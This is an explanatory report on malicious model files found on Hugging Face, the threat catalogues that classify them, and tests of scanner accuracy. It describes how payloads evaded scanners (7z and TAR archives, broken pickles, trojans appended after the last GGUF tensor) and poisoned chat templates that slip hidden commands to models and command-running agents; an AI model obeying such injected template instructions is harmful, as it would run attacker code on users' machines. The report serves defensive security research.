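Security companies and academic researchers regularly publish reports of malicious models they find on public hubs. These reports are the best record of what attackers do in practice. The cases below all come from Hugging Face, and in several of them the hub's scanners had not flagged the model.

### Pickles that connect to an attacker

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two PyTorch models that opened a reverse shell when loaded. A reverse shell connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours. ReversingLabs gave no download count.

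PyTorch normally packs a model in a ZIP archive, but these two used the 7z format, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. PyTorch's loading function cannot open a 7z archive either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. The pickles inside were also broken, with the payload at the beginning and invalid instructions shortly after it.

A pickle's instructions run in order, so the payload runs before the loader reaches the fault. PickleScan first checked whether the whole file was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it was. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle that writes a text file. PickleScan flagged the intact pickle. When the researchers damaged the end of the pickle, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, although loading the pickle still wrote the text file. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan to find threats in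 broken files.

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded another malicious file in an unusual archive format, this time presented as a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ali and Case's dynamic scanner, ModelShield, flagged it three days later. The file opened a reverse shell and contained no weights. It was 10 kilobytes, while a model with its declared settings would need about 300 megabytes. The file was a TAR archive, a format that old versions of PyTorch produced and that PyTorch's loading function still accepts. Liu and colleagues had already shown in a study of evasion techniques that such archives get past hub scanners. Ali and Case know of no earlier attack that used a TAR archive.

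The model had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it, and they write that none of the hub's scanners had detected it. Their advisory, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that each scanner showed either "No issue" or "Queued". A queued scan has not run, so it should not count as a miss. In the advisory, they also blame static scanners in general for expecting ZIP files. That goes too far, because ModelAudit caught a payload in a TAR archive in their own tests.

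It is unclear whether this payload ever gave anyone access. The system calls that Ali and Case recorded end with two short error messages, just after the payload tries to connect. Their lengths match the messages that the shell prints when a server refuses a connection, so the attacker's server was probably not listening then. PyTorch's weights-only mode should also block the payload, so the users at risk were mainly those with a version older than 2.6 and those who had turned the mode off.

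The second model that Ali and Case describe in detail imitated a LoRA file, a small add-on that adjusts an existing model. When loaded, it started a shell and collected the user's name, the computer's name, the system version, the list of user accounts and the environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. It then sent everything to outside servers over an encrypted web connection. Ali and Case do not report the model's download count or what Hugging Face's scanners had shown.

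The researchers kept ModelShield running until August and found two more models that they call real-world malware. One was disguised as MiniLM, a small language model, and started shells when loaded. The other was disguised as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected them one hour and three hours after upload.

Hugging Face's scanners did better in a case that Rapid7, another security company, investigated. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes four PyTorch files from a single account. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them. When loaded, the files ran commands that downloaded a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from afar. One file downloaded the trojan from the same Hugging Face repository. Rapid7 does not say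 how many times the files were downloaded or when they were discovered.

Three of Rapid7's four files were between 495 and 1,583 bytes long, far too small for a neural network. Comparing a file's size with that of the model it supposedly contains would have exposed them and the fake Qwen2 model. The check takes almost no effort, but an attacker can defeat it by adding the payload to a real model.

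### Python code next to the weights

Loading a model can also run Python code from its repository. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user permits this by setting the `trust_remote_code` option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loading as a critical security concern. Two campaigns exploited it in the autumn of 2026.

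The larger one began in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. They targeted owners of servers with graphics processors, which are useful for both running models and mining cryptocurrency.

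The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed competing miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version could escape its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such software, and take over the server.

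By 28 October the most popular repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not caught it. According to Antipov, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code did. A copy from another account was still available when Antipov's article appeared on 31 October.

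Pluto Security has unusually good evidence that this attack worked. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining simultaneously. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

The other campaign lasted less than a day. On 24 November, a new account published what it called a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Instead of weights, the repository contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person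 directing it.

The data-stealing program sent its results to a repository on Hugging Face, so the attacker did not need a separate server. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent.

The fake Llama had three ways of running its code: Python files for users who set `trust_remote_code`, two malicious pickles, and a chat template that tried to break out of the template engine. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickles. The restricted template engine in Transformers blocks the template, but some servers use an unrestricted engine. Neither protection applies to the Python files. Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner would have found nothing, and Hugging Face showed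 no warning.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were fake models. Nine were experiments with malformed files, and the names of the other two suggest they were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back anything from a real victim.

### The five GGUF models that Malspark found

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün published the results of a scan of Hugging Face that Malspark, an open-source security project, had run the previous day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün identified five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives the download figures for each account.

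| Account | Models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated | 1,488 | Hidden Windows program, later a changed chat template |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored | 458 | The same, with the program compressed |
| timdedid | Three "cyber uncensored" Qwen models | 482 in total | Chat template with hidden orders for AI agents |

All five were advertised as "uncensored", a label for language models altered to refuse fewer requests. People who want such a model cannot get it from the original developer, so they have to download it from a stranger.

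The Mir2k attack combined two parts that would each have achieved little alone:

1. On 22 and 24 November, the account uploaded the two models. Each file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes after the last tensor, where GGUF loaders never read. The program, named ollie, is a remote access trojan.
2. On 26 November, the account changed the chat template in both models. The new template added a hidden instruction to the conversation, to begin every answer with a particular line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows.
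3. If a user copied that line and ran it, Windows extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

The delay helped the attacker because anyone who tried the models in the first few days saw ordinary answers. A scanner that checked only the template would also have found nothing wrong. The trojan was already on the computer, so the command did not have to download it, and a network filter that blocks suspicious downloads would not have stopped the trojan from starting.

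The delay also limited the damage. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the trojan but not the instruction that leads to it, and would have had to download the file again to get the complete attack. The published figures do not separate downloads before and after the change, but the Mir2k models had been online for up to four days by then, and Düzgün counted the downloads only a day later.

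Most of the scanning methods in the previous section are poorly suited to detecting this attack. A dynamic scanner could load the model and prompt it without running the trojan, because the last step depends on the user. In the first file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second file, compression hid the trojan from antivirus signatures.

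Extra data at the end of a GGUF file is nevertheless simple to find. If the file continues after the last tensor, a scanner can report the extra data without identifying it. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for such data and for suspicious templates, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the template in the three timdedid models added a fake system message with an order to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup gives the trigger as "What is", so many ordinary questions would have set it off. The files had no program hidden in them, and the attack was aimed at AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer.

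All five models were still online when Düzgün published. Two days later, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all of them. A copy of a timdedid file was still available from Ollama, a popular service for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the file's hash matched the one Düzgün had published. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere, including those on users' own disks.

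Researchers had demonstrated both parts of the Mir2k attack before. Düzgün cites Pillar Security, which showed hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues, who tested such templates on 18 models and four inference engines in 2026. Hiding malware in a model file goes back at least to EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored it in the weights. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined an appended program with a later change to the template.

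The five malicious repositories that the scan found are all GGUF models, so the more relevant rate is five out of 226,310, or about one in 45,000, rather than five out of 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. Even the higher rate is a minimum, since a template can phrase a harmful instruction in ways that a scanner does not recognise. Ali and Case found many more malicious models on Hugging Face that year, mostly in pickle-based formats.

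### How far to trust case reports

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a technique is in use. Until a real example appeared in March 2026, a scanner's developers could have dismissed TAR archives as a theoretical concern. Case reports are much less informative about how common a technique is or how often scanners miss it.

One reason is that researchers find what their tools can detect. ReversingLabs' product has rules for pickles that run code, start programs or use the network, and the company found the two models because they broke those rules. ModelShield would not detect a Windows trojan in unread data at the end of a file, and gguf-radar, which is built for GGUF files, would not detect a malicious pickle. The lack of reported attacks through another format, such as ONNX, may therefore mean only that few people have looked.

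Discovery also depends partly on luck. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

Published reports are also biased towards malicious models that get past the hub's scanners, because these are more newsworthy than models caught on the first day, especially to a company that sells a rival scanner. Rapid7's files, which already had a warning, are the exception among these cases. Such reports can't be used to calculate a scanner's miss rate, because they leave out most of the malicious models it catches.

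It is also hard to tell attacks from experiments. ReversingLabs thought the two models it reported looked more like a proof of concept than an attack on anyone in particular. The fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell came from an organisation called LQCTestingSpace, and its author made 12 changes in two days, which suggests that someone was still developing the payload. The model that collected information about its host was called "test-lora-weights". Ali and Case confirmed 41 malicious models in their spring scan but describe only two as real-world malware.

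Some researchers openly store test files on the hub. *llama.cpp GGUF loader*, by kpanuragh, provides malformed GGUF files that crash llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. The files contain no payload and accompany a vulnerability report to huntr, which rewards people for finding such flaws. A scanner should still flag them, as it should flag a reverse shell uploaded as an experiment, because either can harm a stranger who loads it. But a count that includes such files is a poor measure of how many criminals are uploading malicious models.

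Download counts are the least reliable part of these reports. The title of Düzgün's article refers to "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A person who downloaded one of the five models was not necessarily harmed either, because the Mir2k attack required someone to run the command and the timdedid attack required an agent with command-line access.

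Many downloads are probably automated. The fake MiniLM model already had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of upload. So many people are unlikely to have found and wanted an unknown account's model that quickly. Scanners such as ModelShield have to download models to test them, and other automated systems presumably do the same.

Attackers may also inflate a repository's download and like counts to make it look trustworthy. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the malware was in a script next to the model, and that the script stole information from Windows computers if the user ran it. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer concluded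 that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository were probably automatically generated, and that the download count might be artificial too.

The download count can also be too low, because it leaves out copies on other sites, such as the 173 downloads from Ollama. Direct evidence of harm is more useful when researchers can get it. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, the $5,000 in the miner's wallet and the nine machines that started mining together are better evidence of harm than the 32,000 downloads.

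## How findings become entries in a threat catalogue

A published report of a malicious model protects people from that model and its exact copies. To catch the next attack of the same kind, someone has to work out what made the first one possible, describe it in general terms and write a rule that detects it. The descriptions go into threat catalogues, where each has a short identifier that a scanner can report and a user can look up.

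### From a finding to a detection rule

A catalogue entry can start from several kinds of finding, and different people check each kind.

| Starting point | Who checks it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The researchers who found it, and the hub that removes the model | A report, often with file hashes and server addresses |
| Bug-bounty submission | The company that pays the bounty | The catalogue entry and scan results |
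| Academic paper | The journal's or conference's reviewers | The paper, often with code |
| Vulnerability notice | The software's maintainers and the body that issues the CVE number | The CVE record |

The bounty platform huntr belonged to Protect AI, which the security company Palo Alto Networks has since bought. In October 2024, when Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face, huntr launched a programme for flaws in model files. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for one involving any other format. Huntr aimed to review each submission within 45 days. The programme was in beta, and huntr could not yet confirm whether a finding would get a CVE number or when its details would become public.

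By April 2025 the programme had received more than 200 reports, and Protect AI had incorporated the findings into its Guardian scanner. CVE-2025-1550, a flaw reported through huntr, let a Keras file run code despite the library's protections. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* credits the researcher Mevlüt Akçam with finding it before Google filed the CVE. According to Protect AI, Guardian was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public.

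In this process, one company pays for the reports, judges them, writes the catalogue entries and sells the scanner. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes Insights DB, a public site that rates every public Hugging Face model as safe, unsafe or suspicious. Anyone who disagrees with a finding can report it there, but outsiders can't challenge the rules behind the findings.

Maintainers of open-source software also check the flaws reported in it. In its *Participation Guidelines*, huntr promises to respect maintainers' decisions but reserves the right to overrule some who decline to issue a CVE. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the Apache Software Foundation explains that it no longer accepts reports through huntr because their number "exploded and the quality imploded", perhaps as a result of AI writing tools. Huntr later announced that it would take no new reports about open-source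 projects after 30 June 2026 and would focus on competitions in exploiting AI systems.

An attack described in a paper does not always become a scanner rule. Liu and colleagues had already shown that TAR archives get past hub scanners, yet when the fake Qwen2 model used one in March 2026, no scanner on Hugging Face flagged it. A vulnerability notice can also lead to a rule that is too broad. Ali and Case found that ModelAudit's pattern for one PyTorch vulnerability, CVE-2026-24747, also matched the ordinary weights of harmless models.

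Incident reports often contain indicators of compromise, which are traces of a particular attack, such as a file's hash or the address of the attacker's server. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), at the telecoms company Orange, propose a knowledge base that would collect these indicators for each phase of the AI supply chain. A published hash was enough for KIberblick to identify a malicious GGUF file that someone had copied to Ollama. But a hash identifies only exact copies, so a catalogue also needs entries that describe what related attacks have in common.

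### What a PAIT identifier means

Protect AI started the PAIT catalogue, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts. An identifier such as PAIT-TF-301 consists of the catalogue's name, a code for the format (here TensorFlow) and a number. The number's first digit gives the class of threat:

- **100 to 199:** deserialization threats, which act when the model is loaded.
- **200 to 299:** backdoor threats, in which someone has added a hidden path to the model's architecture that changes its output when a trigger appears in the input.
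- **300 to 399:** runtime threats, which act when someone uses the model.

The backdoors in the 200s are built into the model's architecture, unlike harmful behaviour trained into the weights. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as a parallel path from input to output. In formats such as ONNX and SavedModel, that path is part of the stored graph, so a scanner can look for it without running the model.

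The last two digits have no fixed meaning, as these results from Insights DB show.

| Identifier | Description | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| PAIT-PKL-100 | Pickle runs arbitrary code on loading | Unsafe |
| PAIT-KERAS-100 | Keras Lambda layer can execute code on loading | Suspicious |
| PAIT-KERAS-101 | Keras Lambda layer runs arbitrary code on loading | Unsafe |
| PAIT-ARV-100 | Archive can write to the file system on loading | Unsafe |
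| PAIT-ONNX-200 | ONNX model contains an architectural backdoor | Suspicious |
| PAIT-TF-300 | SavedModel contains unknown operators | Suspicious |
| PAIT-TF-301 | SavedModel contains unsafe operators | Unsafe |

Of findings 100 and 101, the more serious is 101 for Keras but 100 for pickle. PAIT-PKL-100 means the scanner found potentially malicious code that will run when the model is loaded. PAIT-PKL-101 means it found a suspicious operator, roughly a callable in a pickle, but could not conclude that the code was malicious. For a PKL-101 finding, Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* asks the model's author either to fix the model or to explain why the operator is legitimate.

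Neither pickle entry lists the callables that count as malicious or suspicious, so a reader cannot predict how Guardian would classify a borderline file, such as Hugging Face's demonstration pickle that uses `exec` to print a message. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as "unsafe" even when no one intended harm, because attackers can make a payload look innocent.

The catalogue has some inconsistencies. PAIT-TCHST-301 covers TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores both code and pickles. The entry's title refers to code that runs at "Model Load Time", but Palo Alto Networks files it under runtime threats. An entry's description can also change while its identifier stays the same. In an earlier copy of *ScanMe / Models*, on Protect AI's site, PAIT-TF-301 was "Arbitrary Code Execution". In Palo Alto Networks' copy, it is "Unsafe Operator Execution". The new wording is more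 accurate, since an operator that writes a file does not by itself run arbitrary code, but anyone comparing old and new scan results needs to know about the change.

### Entries for archives, graphs and configuration files

PAIT-ARV-100 covers "archive slip". An archive stores a path for each file inside it, and a malicious path can lead outside the folder where the user unpacks the archive. Unpacking the archive can then overwrite a program or settings file elsewhere on the computer. Palo Alto Networks names NeMo, Nvidia's framework for building AI models, as one that uses archives, but the entry applies to model archives in general.

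TensorFlow has three runtime entries, which differ in the operators they concern:

- **PAIT-TF-300** covers operators that are not part of TensorFlow. The scanner flags them because it does not know what they do.
- **PAIT-TF-301** covers standard operators that an attacker can misuse, such as `WriteFile`.
- **PAIT-TF-302** covers operators that read files. Reading a file does not send it anywhere, but Palo Alto Networks warns that an attacker could combine it with other techniques to leak data.

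LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is a compact format for phones and other small devices. Palo Alto Networks has a single LiteRT entry that covers both unknown operators and standard ones such as `WriteFile`, whereas SavedModel has a separate entry for each of these problems.

A llamafile packs a language model and the software needed to run it into a single program, so executable code in the file is expected. PAIT-LMAFL-300 therefore flags "non-standard" code. Much of the program is identical in every llamafile, so Palo Alto Networks recommends comparing those parts with known checksums or signatures and refusing to run the file if they differ.

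Some entries concern files that contain no weights. For example, Palo Alto Networks has an entry for suspicious Hydra instructions in YAML or JSON configuration files. Hydra is an open-source tool that creates the Python objects named in a configuration file. The entry applies even to some models that keep their weights in safetensors, such as those for Apple's ml-flextok.

A configuration file can also name a second model, which the library loads automatically. Palo Alto Networks calls this a transitive threat, because a clean model can bring in an unsafe one. An attacker can leave the second model harmless until people have scanned and adopted the first, then add the payload. The first model becomes dangerous without any change to its own files, so its scan result can go out of date.

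### How entries become rules for customers

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes the last step. The scanner looks inside a file to identify its format, selects the threats that apply to that format and runs the matching checks. It then groups the findings under broader rules, so a customer can block all code that runs when a model is loaded without handling each format separately.

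Pickles with malicious code (PKL-100) come under the "Load Time Code Execution Check". Pickles with suspicious code that is not confirmed as malicious (PKL-101) come under the "Suspicious Model Components Check". A company can therefore block PKL-100 findings and let PKL-101 findings through, so the boundary between the two entries matters. Protect AI has not published how its scanner draws that boundary.

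Another rule checks whether a file's format is on an approved list, which by default includes safetensors, JSON and YAML. JSON and YAML files can contain hidden Hydra instructions, so a dangerous configuration file can pass this rule. Finding the instructions requires a separate check of the file's contents.

The documentation includes a sample result for a GGUF file, which fails partly because of PAIT-GGUF-101, the entry for malicious code in a chat template. According to the message, the model "will execute remote code" because its template contains `__class__`, a Python attribute that attackers use to escape the template engine. Whether the code runs depends on the user's software. JFrog lists the same threat in a rival catalogue as *GGUF-SSTI* and traces it to CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in the library llama-cpp-python. JFrog notes that the attack works only in llama-cpp-python versions before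 0.2.72, and not in other GGUF programs such as Ollama.

JFrog's reassurance is now outdated. infosecge's *SGLang GGUF RCE CVE-2026-5760* describes a similar flaw in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. SGLang executed templates in an unrestricted engine. A catalogue entry for a file cannot establish for certain whether the file is dangerous to a particular user, because the risk changes with each new flaw or fix in the software that opens it.

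### Weaknesses and attacker techniques

PAIT sorts threats by file format and by when they act. Other catalogues sort them by weakness, by the attacker's technique or by what the payload does.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of software mistake, while CVE lists individual flaws. CWE-502, deserializing untrusted data without enough checks, is very broad. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for it lists 4,854 vulnerabilities, many of them unrelated to machine learning. Other catalogues refer to CWE and CVE. One example is *TID-326*, an entry on insecure deserialization in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It links to CWE-502 and to CVEs that illustrate it.

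Both systems describe software faults, and a malicious model is not one. A pickle that opens a reverse shell uses the format as its designers intended. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) similarly places poisoned training data and models outside the scope of CVE. Someone who searches only vulnerability databases will therefore miss many malicious models.

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use, such as running commands in a shell. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems, reuses many of these aims and adds others, such as gaining access to an AI model. An attack usually corresponds to several entries, one for each step.

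### ModelShield's eight classes of behaviour

Ali and Case sorted ModelShield's 195 patterns into classes by what a payload does on the victim's computer. They based the patterns on reports of malicious models and on documented attack techniques, and matched each class to techniques in ATT&CK. The last column of the table shows how many of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face in spring 2026 belong to each class. Some models belong to more than one.

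| Class | Example | Patterns | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB1: theft of sensitive information | Sending a private key to a server | 83 | 1 |
| AB2: backdoor or persistence | Changing settings to keep access after a restart | 21 | 0 |
| AB3: system manipulation | Deleting logs | 34 | 4 |
| AB4: malicious code execution | Starting a shell | 15 | 30 |
| AB5: cryptojacking | Running a cryptocurrency miner | 7 | 0 |
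| AB6: remote control | Opening a reverse shell | 16 | 14 |
| AB7: ransomware | Encrypting the user's files | 8 | 0 |
| AB8: privilege escalation | Gaining administrator rights | 11 | 1 |

AB1 has the most patterns because there are many kinds of secret to steal and several ways to send them. Only one of the 41 models matched any of its patterns, while 30 matched at least one of the 15 patterns in AB4. The theft patterns may still be needed, because the sample probably consists mostly of demonstrations, and running a single command is enough to demonstrate an attack. At least 31 of the 41 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names.

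The 195th pattern came from the search for missed behaviour, in which GPT-5.5 flagged a hidden `touch` command. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 each model's system calls, a description of what harmless models normally do and the definitions of the eight classes. They asked it to rate each one as benign, suspicious or malicious, state its confidence, identify the relevant calls and match them to ATT&CK techniques. The researchers reviewed the finding and then added the pattern to AB4.

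One of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from a harmless model in which Python repeatedly checked the folders where it looks for modules. GPT-5.5 misclassified these checks as hidden import commands. Finding only one new pattern is weak evidence that few types of attack are missing from the catalogue, because GPT-5.5 analysed only behaviour that occurred during the test.

### Classifying the 2026 reverse-shell model

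The fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found in March 2026 is useful for comparing the catalogues because its attack is simple. A pickle inside a PyTorch file starts a shell that tries to connect to the attacker's server. Ali and Case assigned the ATT&CK and ModelShield entries below, and the others follow from each catalogue's definitions.

| Catalogue | Entry | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
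| PAIT | PAIT-PYTCH-100 | A PyTorch file that runs arbitrary code on loading |
| CWE | CWE-502 | The weakness in software that loads such a file without checks |
| CVE | None | The attack needs no flaw in a particular product |
| ATLAS | AML.T0010.003 and AML.T0011.000 | Supplying a malicious model; getting a user to open an unsafe AI file |
| ATT&CK | T1059.004 and T1071 | Running a Unix shell; communicating over an application protocol |
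| ModelShield | AB4 and AB6 | Malicious code execution; remote control |

These entries are compatible but suit different readers. A user deciding whether to load the file needs the PAIT entry, and a developer of loading software needs the CWE one. Someone investigating a computer that has already loaded the model would learn more from ATT&CK or ModelShield, which describe traces the payload leaves on the system.

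Some of the choices are debatable. T1071 is meant for protocols such as those for web traffic or email, but this shell used a plain network connection. T1095, which covers communication below the application level, is arguably a better match, and Ali and Case list it among the techniques for AB6. They also record the model as acting in the execution phase, although their trace shows that the payload started when the victim's software loaded the file, which makes it a load-time threat by PAIT's definitions.

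### Why the GGUF campaign fits badly

The two Mir2k models from November 2026 are harder to match to a catalogue entry. Each had a Windows trojan after the last tensor and a chat template that made the model recommend a command to start the trojan. The obvious candidate, PAIT-GGUF-101, is for malicious GGUF chat templates containing code that executes when the model is loaded, according to Palo Alto Networks. The Mir2k template only adds text to the conversation.

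The test that comes with PAIT-GGUF-101 would also miss the attack. It runs the template in a restricted engine and checks whether the engine reports a security error. A template that only adds text causes no such error. The test also supplies no conversation, so a template that activates only on a trigger phrase, like those in the three timdedid models, would do nothing. If the template fails for any other reason, the test counts that as a pass.

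Other researchers have classified this threat in a way that fits the campaign better. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* treats a poisoned template as an inference-time risk, meaning it acts while the model is answering, even if the rest of the file is legitimate. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* uses the same category. In PAIT's numbering, that would put the threat in the 300s, not with the load-time threats.

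The appended trojan creates a separate problem. The GGUF-101 entry is only about the template and does not mention data after the last tensor.

The campaign does not qualify for a CVE entry, because the GGUF loader and the template engine both worked as designed. CWE-502 is also a poor match, because loading the file does not start the attack. ModelShield's remote-control class would fit the trojan once it ran, but ModelShield does not support GGUF or monitor Windows programs.

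ATT&CK and ATLAS fit best because they divide an attack into steps. ATT&CK has techniques for hiding a payload in another file, persuading a user to run something and using PowerShell, and ATLAS has one for prompt injection, or slipping instructions into a language model's input. Together they describe nearly the whole campaign. But a scanner's developer can't learn from them which bytes to check. For that, a catalogue would need two new entries, one for unexplained data at the end of a GGUF file and one for templates that add instructions to the conversation.

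### What an entry proves about a scanner

Protect AI presents new PAIT entries as "detection modules", so an entry normally comes with some kind of rule, but that rule may not work on every file that fits the description. PAIT-PYTCH-100 appeared in scan results as early as November 2024, and the fake Qwen2 model matches it exactly, yet none of the scanners on Hugging Face had flagged the model. Either Protect AI's scanner had failed to detect the threat, perhaps because of the TAR archive, or it had not yet scanned the file.

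ModelShield's catalogue is easier to check than PAIT's because each entry is a rule, and Ali and Case have published the patterns with the source code, so anyone can run them against a test file. PAIT's entries give a description and a verdict, so readers have to test the scanner without seeing its rules. A buyer can still use PAIT's entries as a list of things to test.

The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor measure of its completeness. *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (Swanson, October 2025) reports that Palo Alto Networks' scanner covers more than 25 threat patterns and over 20 model formats. Public pages show at least 20 different PAIT entries, which is consistent with the threat figure. The company's *Prisma AIRS* page now advertises "25+ categories of threats" and more than 35 file types. If the two sources count the same things, the scanner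 has gained many formats without a visible change in the number of threats.

Catalogues also divide threats differently, and splitting one entry into two raises the count without detecting any more files. PAIT has separate entries for malicious code in pickle, PyTorch and joblib files, although all three rely on pickle. CWE-502 covers all of them in one entry. ModelShield has 195 patterns, including 83 for detecting information theft, but none would detect the Mir2k template.

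The sources of findings also affect the number of entries for each format. Huntr's model-file programme offered twice as much for other formats as for pickle, which gave researchers a reason to look beyond the format where Ali and Case found the most malicious models. This is a sensible way to discover new threats before attackers use them, but it means that the entry counts partly reflect the rewards on offer.

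## Accuracy tests on labelled files

A catalogue entry describes a threat that a scanner should detect. To measure how often a scanner succeeds, researchers run it on files already labelled malicious or harmless and count its mistakes. The results vary widely between tests. PickleScan, for example, flagged none of the harmless files in one test, 6% in another and all of them in a third. Most of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the files, what they meant by "malicious" and how they ran the tools.

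### The PickleBall dataset

Kellas and colleagues collected 336 pickle-based files, 252 benign and 84 malicious, to test their restricted loader, PickleBall. Other researchers have reused the collection, so their results can be compared.

For the benign part, Kellas and colleagues reviewed 400 of the most downloaded pickle models on Hugging Face and found 16 libraries that suited PickleBall's method, which needs a library with its own class of model. They then gathered models with at least 100 downloads a month for each library. The 252 models are spread unevenly across the libraries. Sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, supplied 76, and two YOLO libraries for recognising objects in images supplied another 63. Three libraries supplied one model each.

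Kellas and colleagues treated these models as harmless based on their popularity, and also looked at scanner warnings and traced unexpected callables back to the library's source code. They acknowledge that a malicious model could still be among them.

Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where they had been found by ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, or MalHug, which searches model files for suspicious code. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to evade scanners. The collection therefore contains almost no attacks that both ModelTracer and MalHug miss, however common such attacks may be on Hugging Face. Scanners that work similarly to these two probably score better here than they would on malicious files in general.

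### The 2025 results and the 2026 rerun

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools in 2025. Ali and Case used the same files in 2026 to compare ModelShield with six other tools. In the table, false alarms include cases where a restricted loader refused to load a harmless model. A dash means the study did not test the tool.

| Tool | Missed, 2025 | False alarms, 2025 | Missed, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 | F1 |
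|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0.77 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 0 | 95 | – | – | 0.64 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | – | – | 0.69 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 0.86 |
| PickleScan | – | – | 5 | 16 | 0.88 |
| ModelAudit | – | – | 2 | 91 | 0.64 |
| Fickling | – | – | 82 | 252 | 0.01 |
| DynaHug | – | – | 0 | 252 | 0.40 |
| ModelShield | – | – | 37 | 0 | 0.72 |

DynaHug flagged every file. Because a quarter of the files in this collection are malicious, this gives it an F1 of 0.40, which is a useful baseline.

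ModelScan's figures are the same in both years. Kellas and colleagues write at one point that it raised no false alarms, but their table lists 16, as does the rerun. PickleBall's figures are also identical. Ali and Case list the versions of the static scanners they ran but give none for PickleBall, so they may have taken its figures from the original paper.

Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed. Five used callables that were not on its denylist. Three used functions such as NumPy's `load` to bring in a further payload during loading, which ModelScan could not inspect in advance. The last file contained several `STOP` instructions, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Python's loader also stops there, so the payload after it would not run unless another program loaded the file in an unusual way.

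PickleScan missed five files for similar reasons, including payloads in a pickle nested inside another pickle. It also raised the same 16 false alarms as ModelScan, because both denylists include `getattr`.

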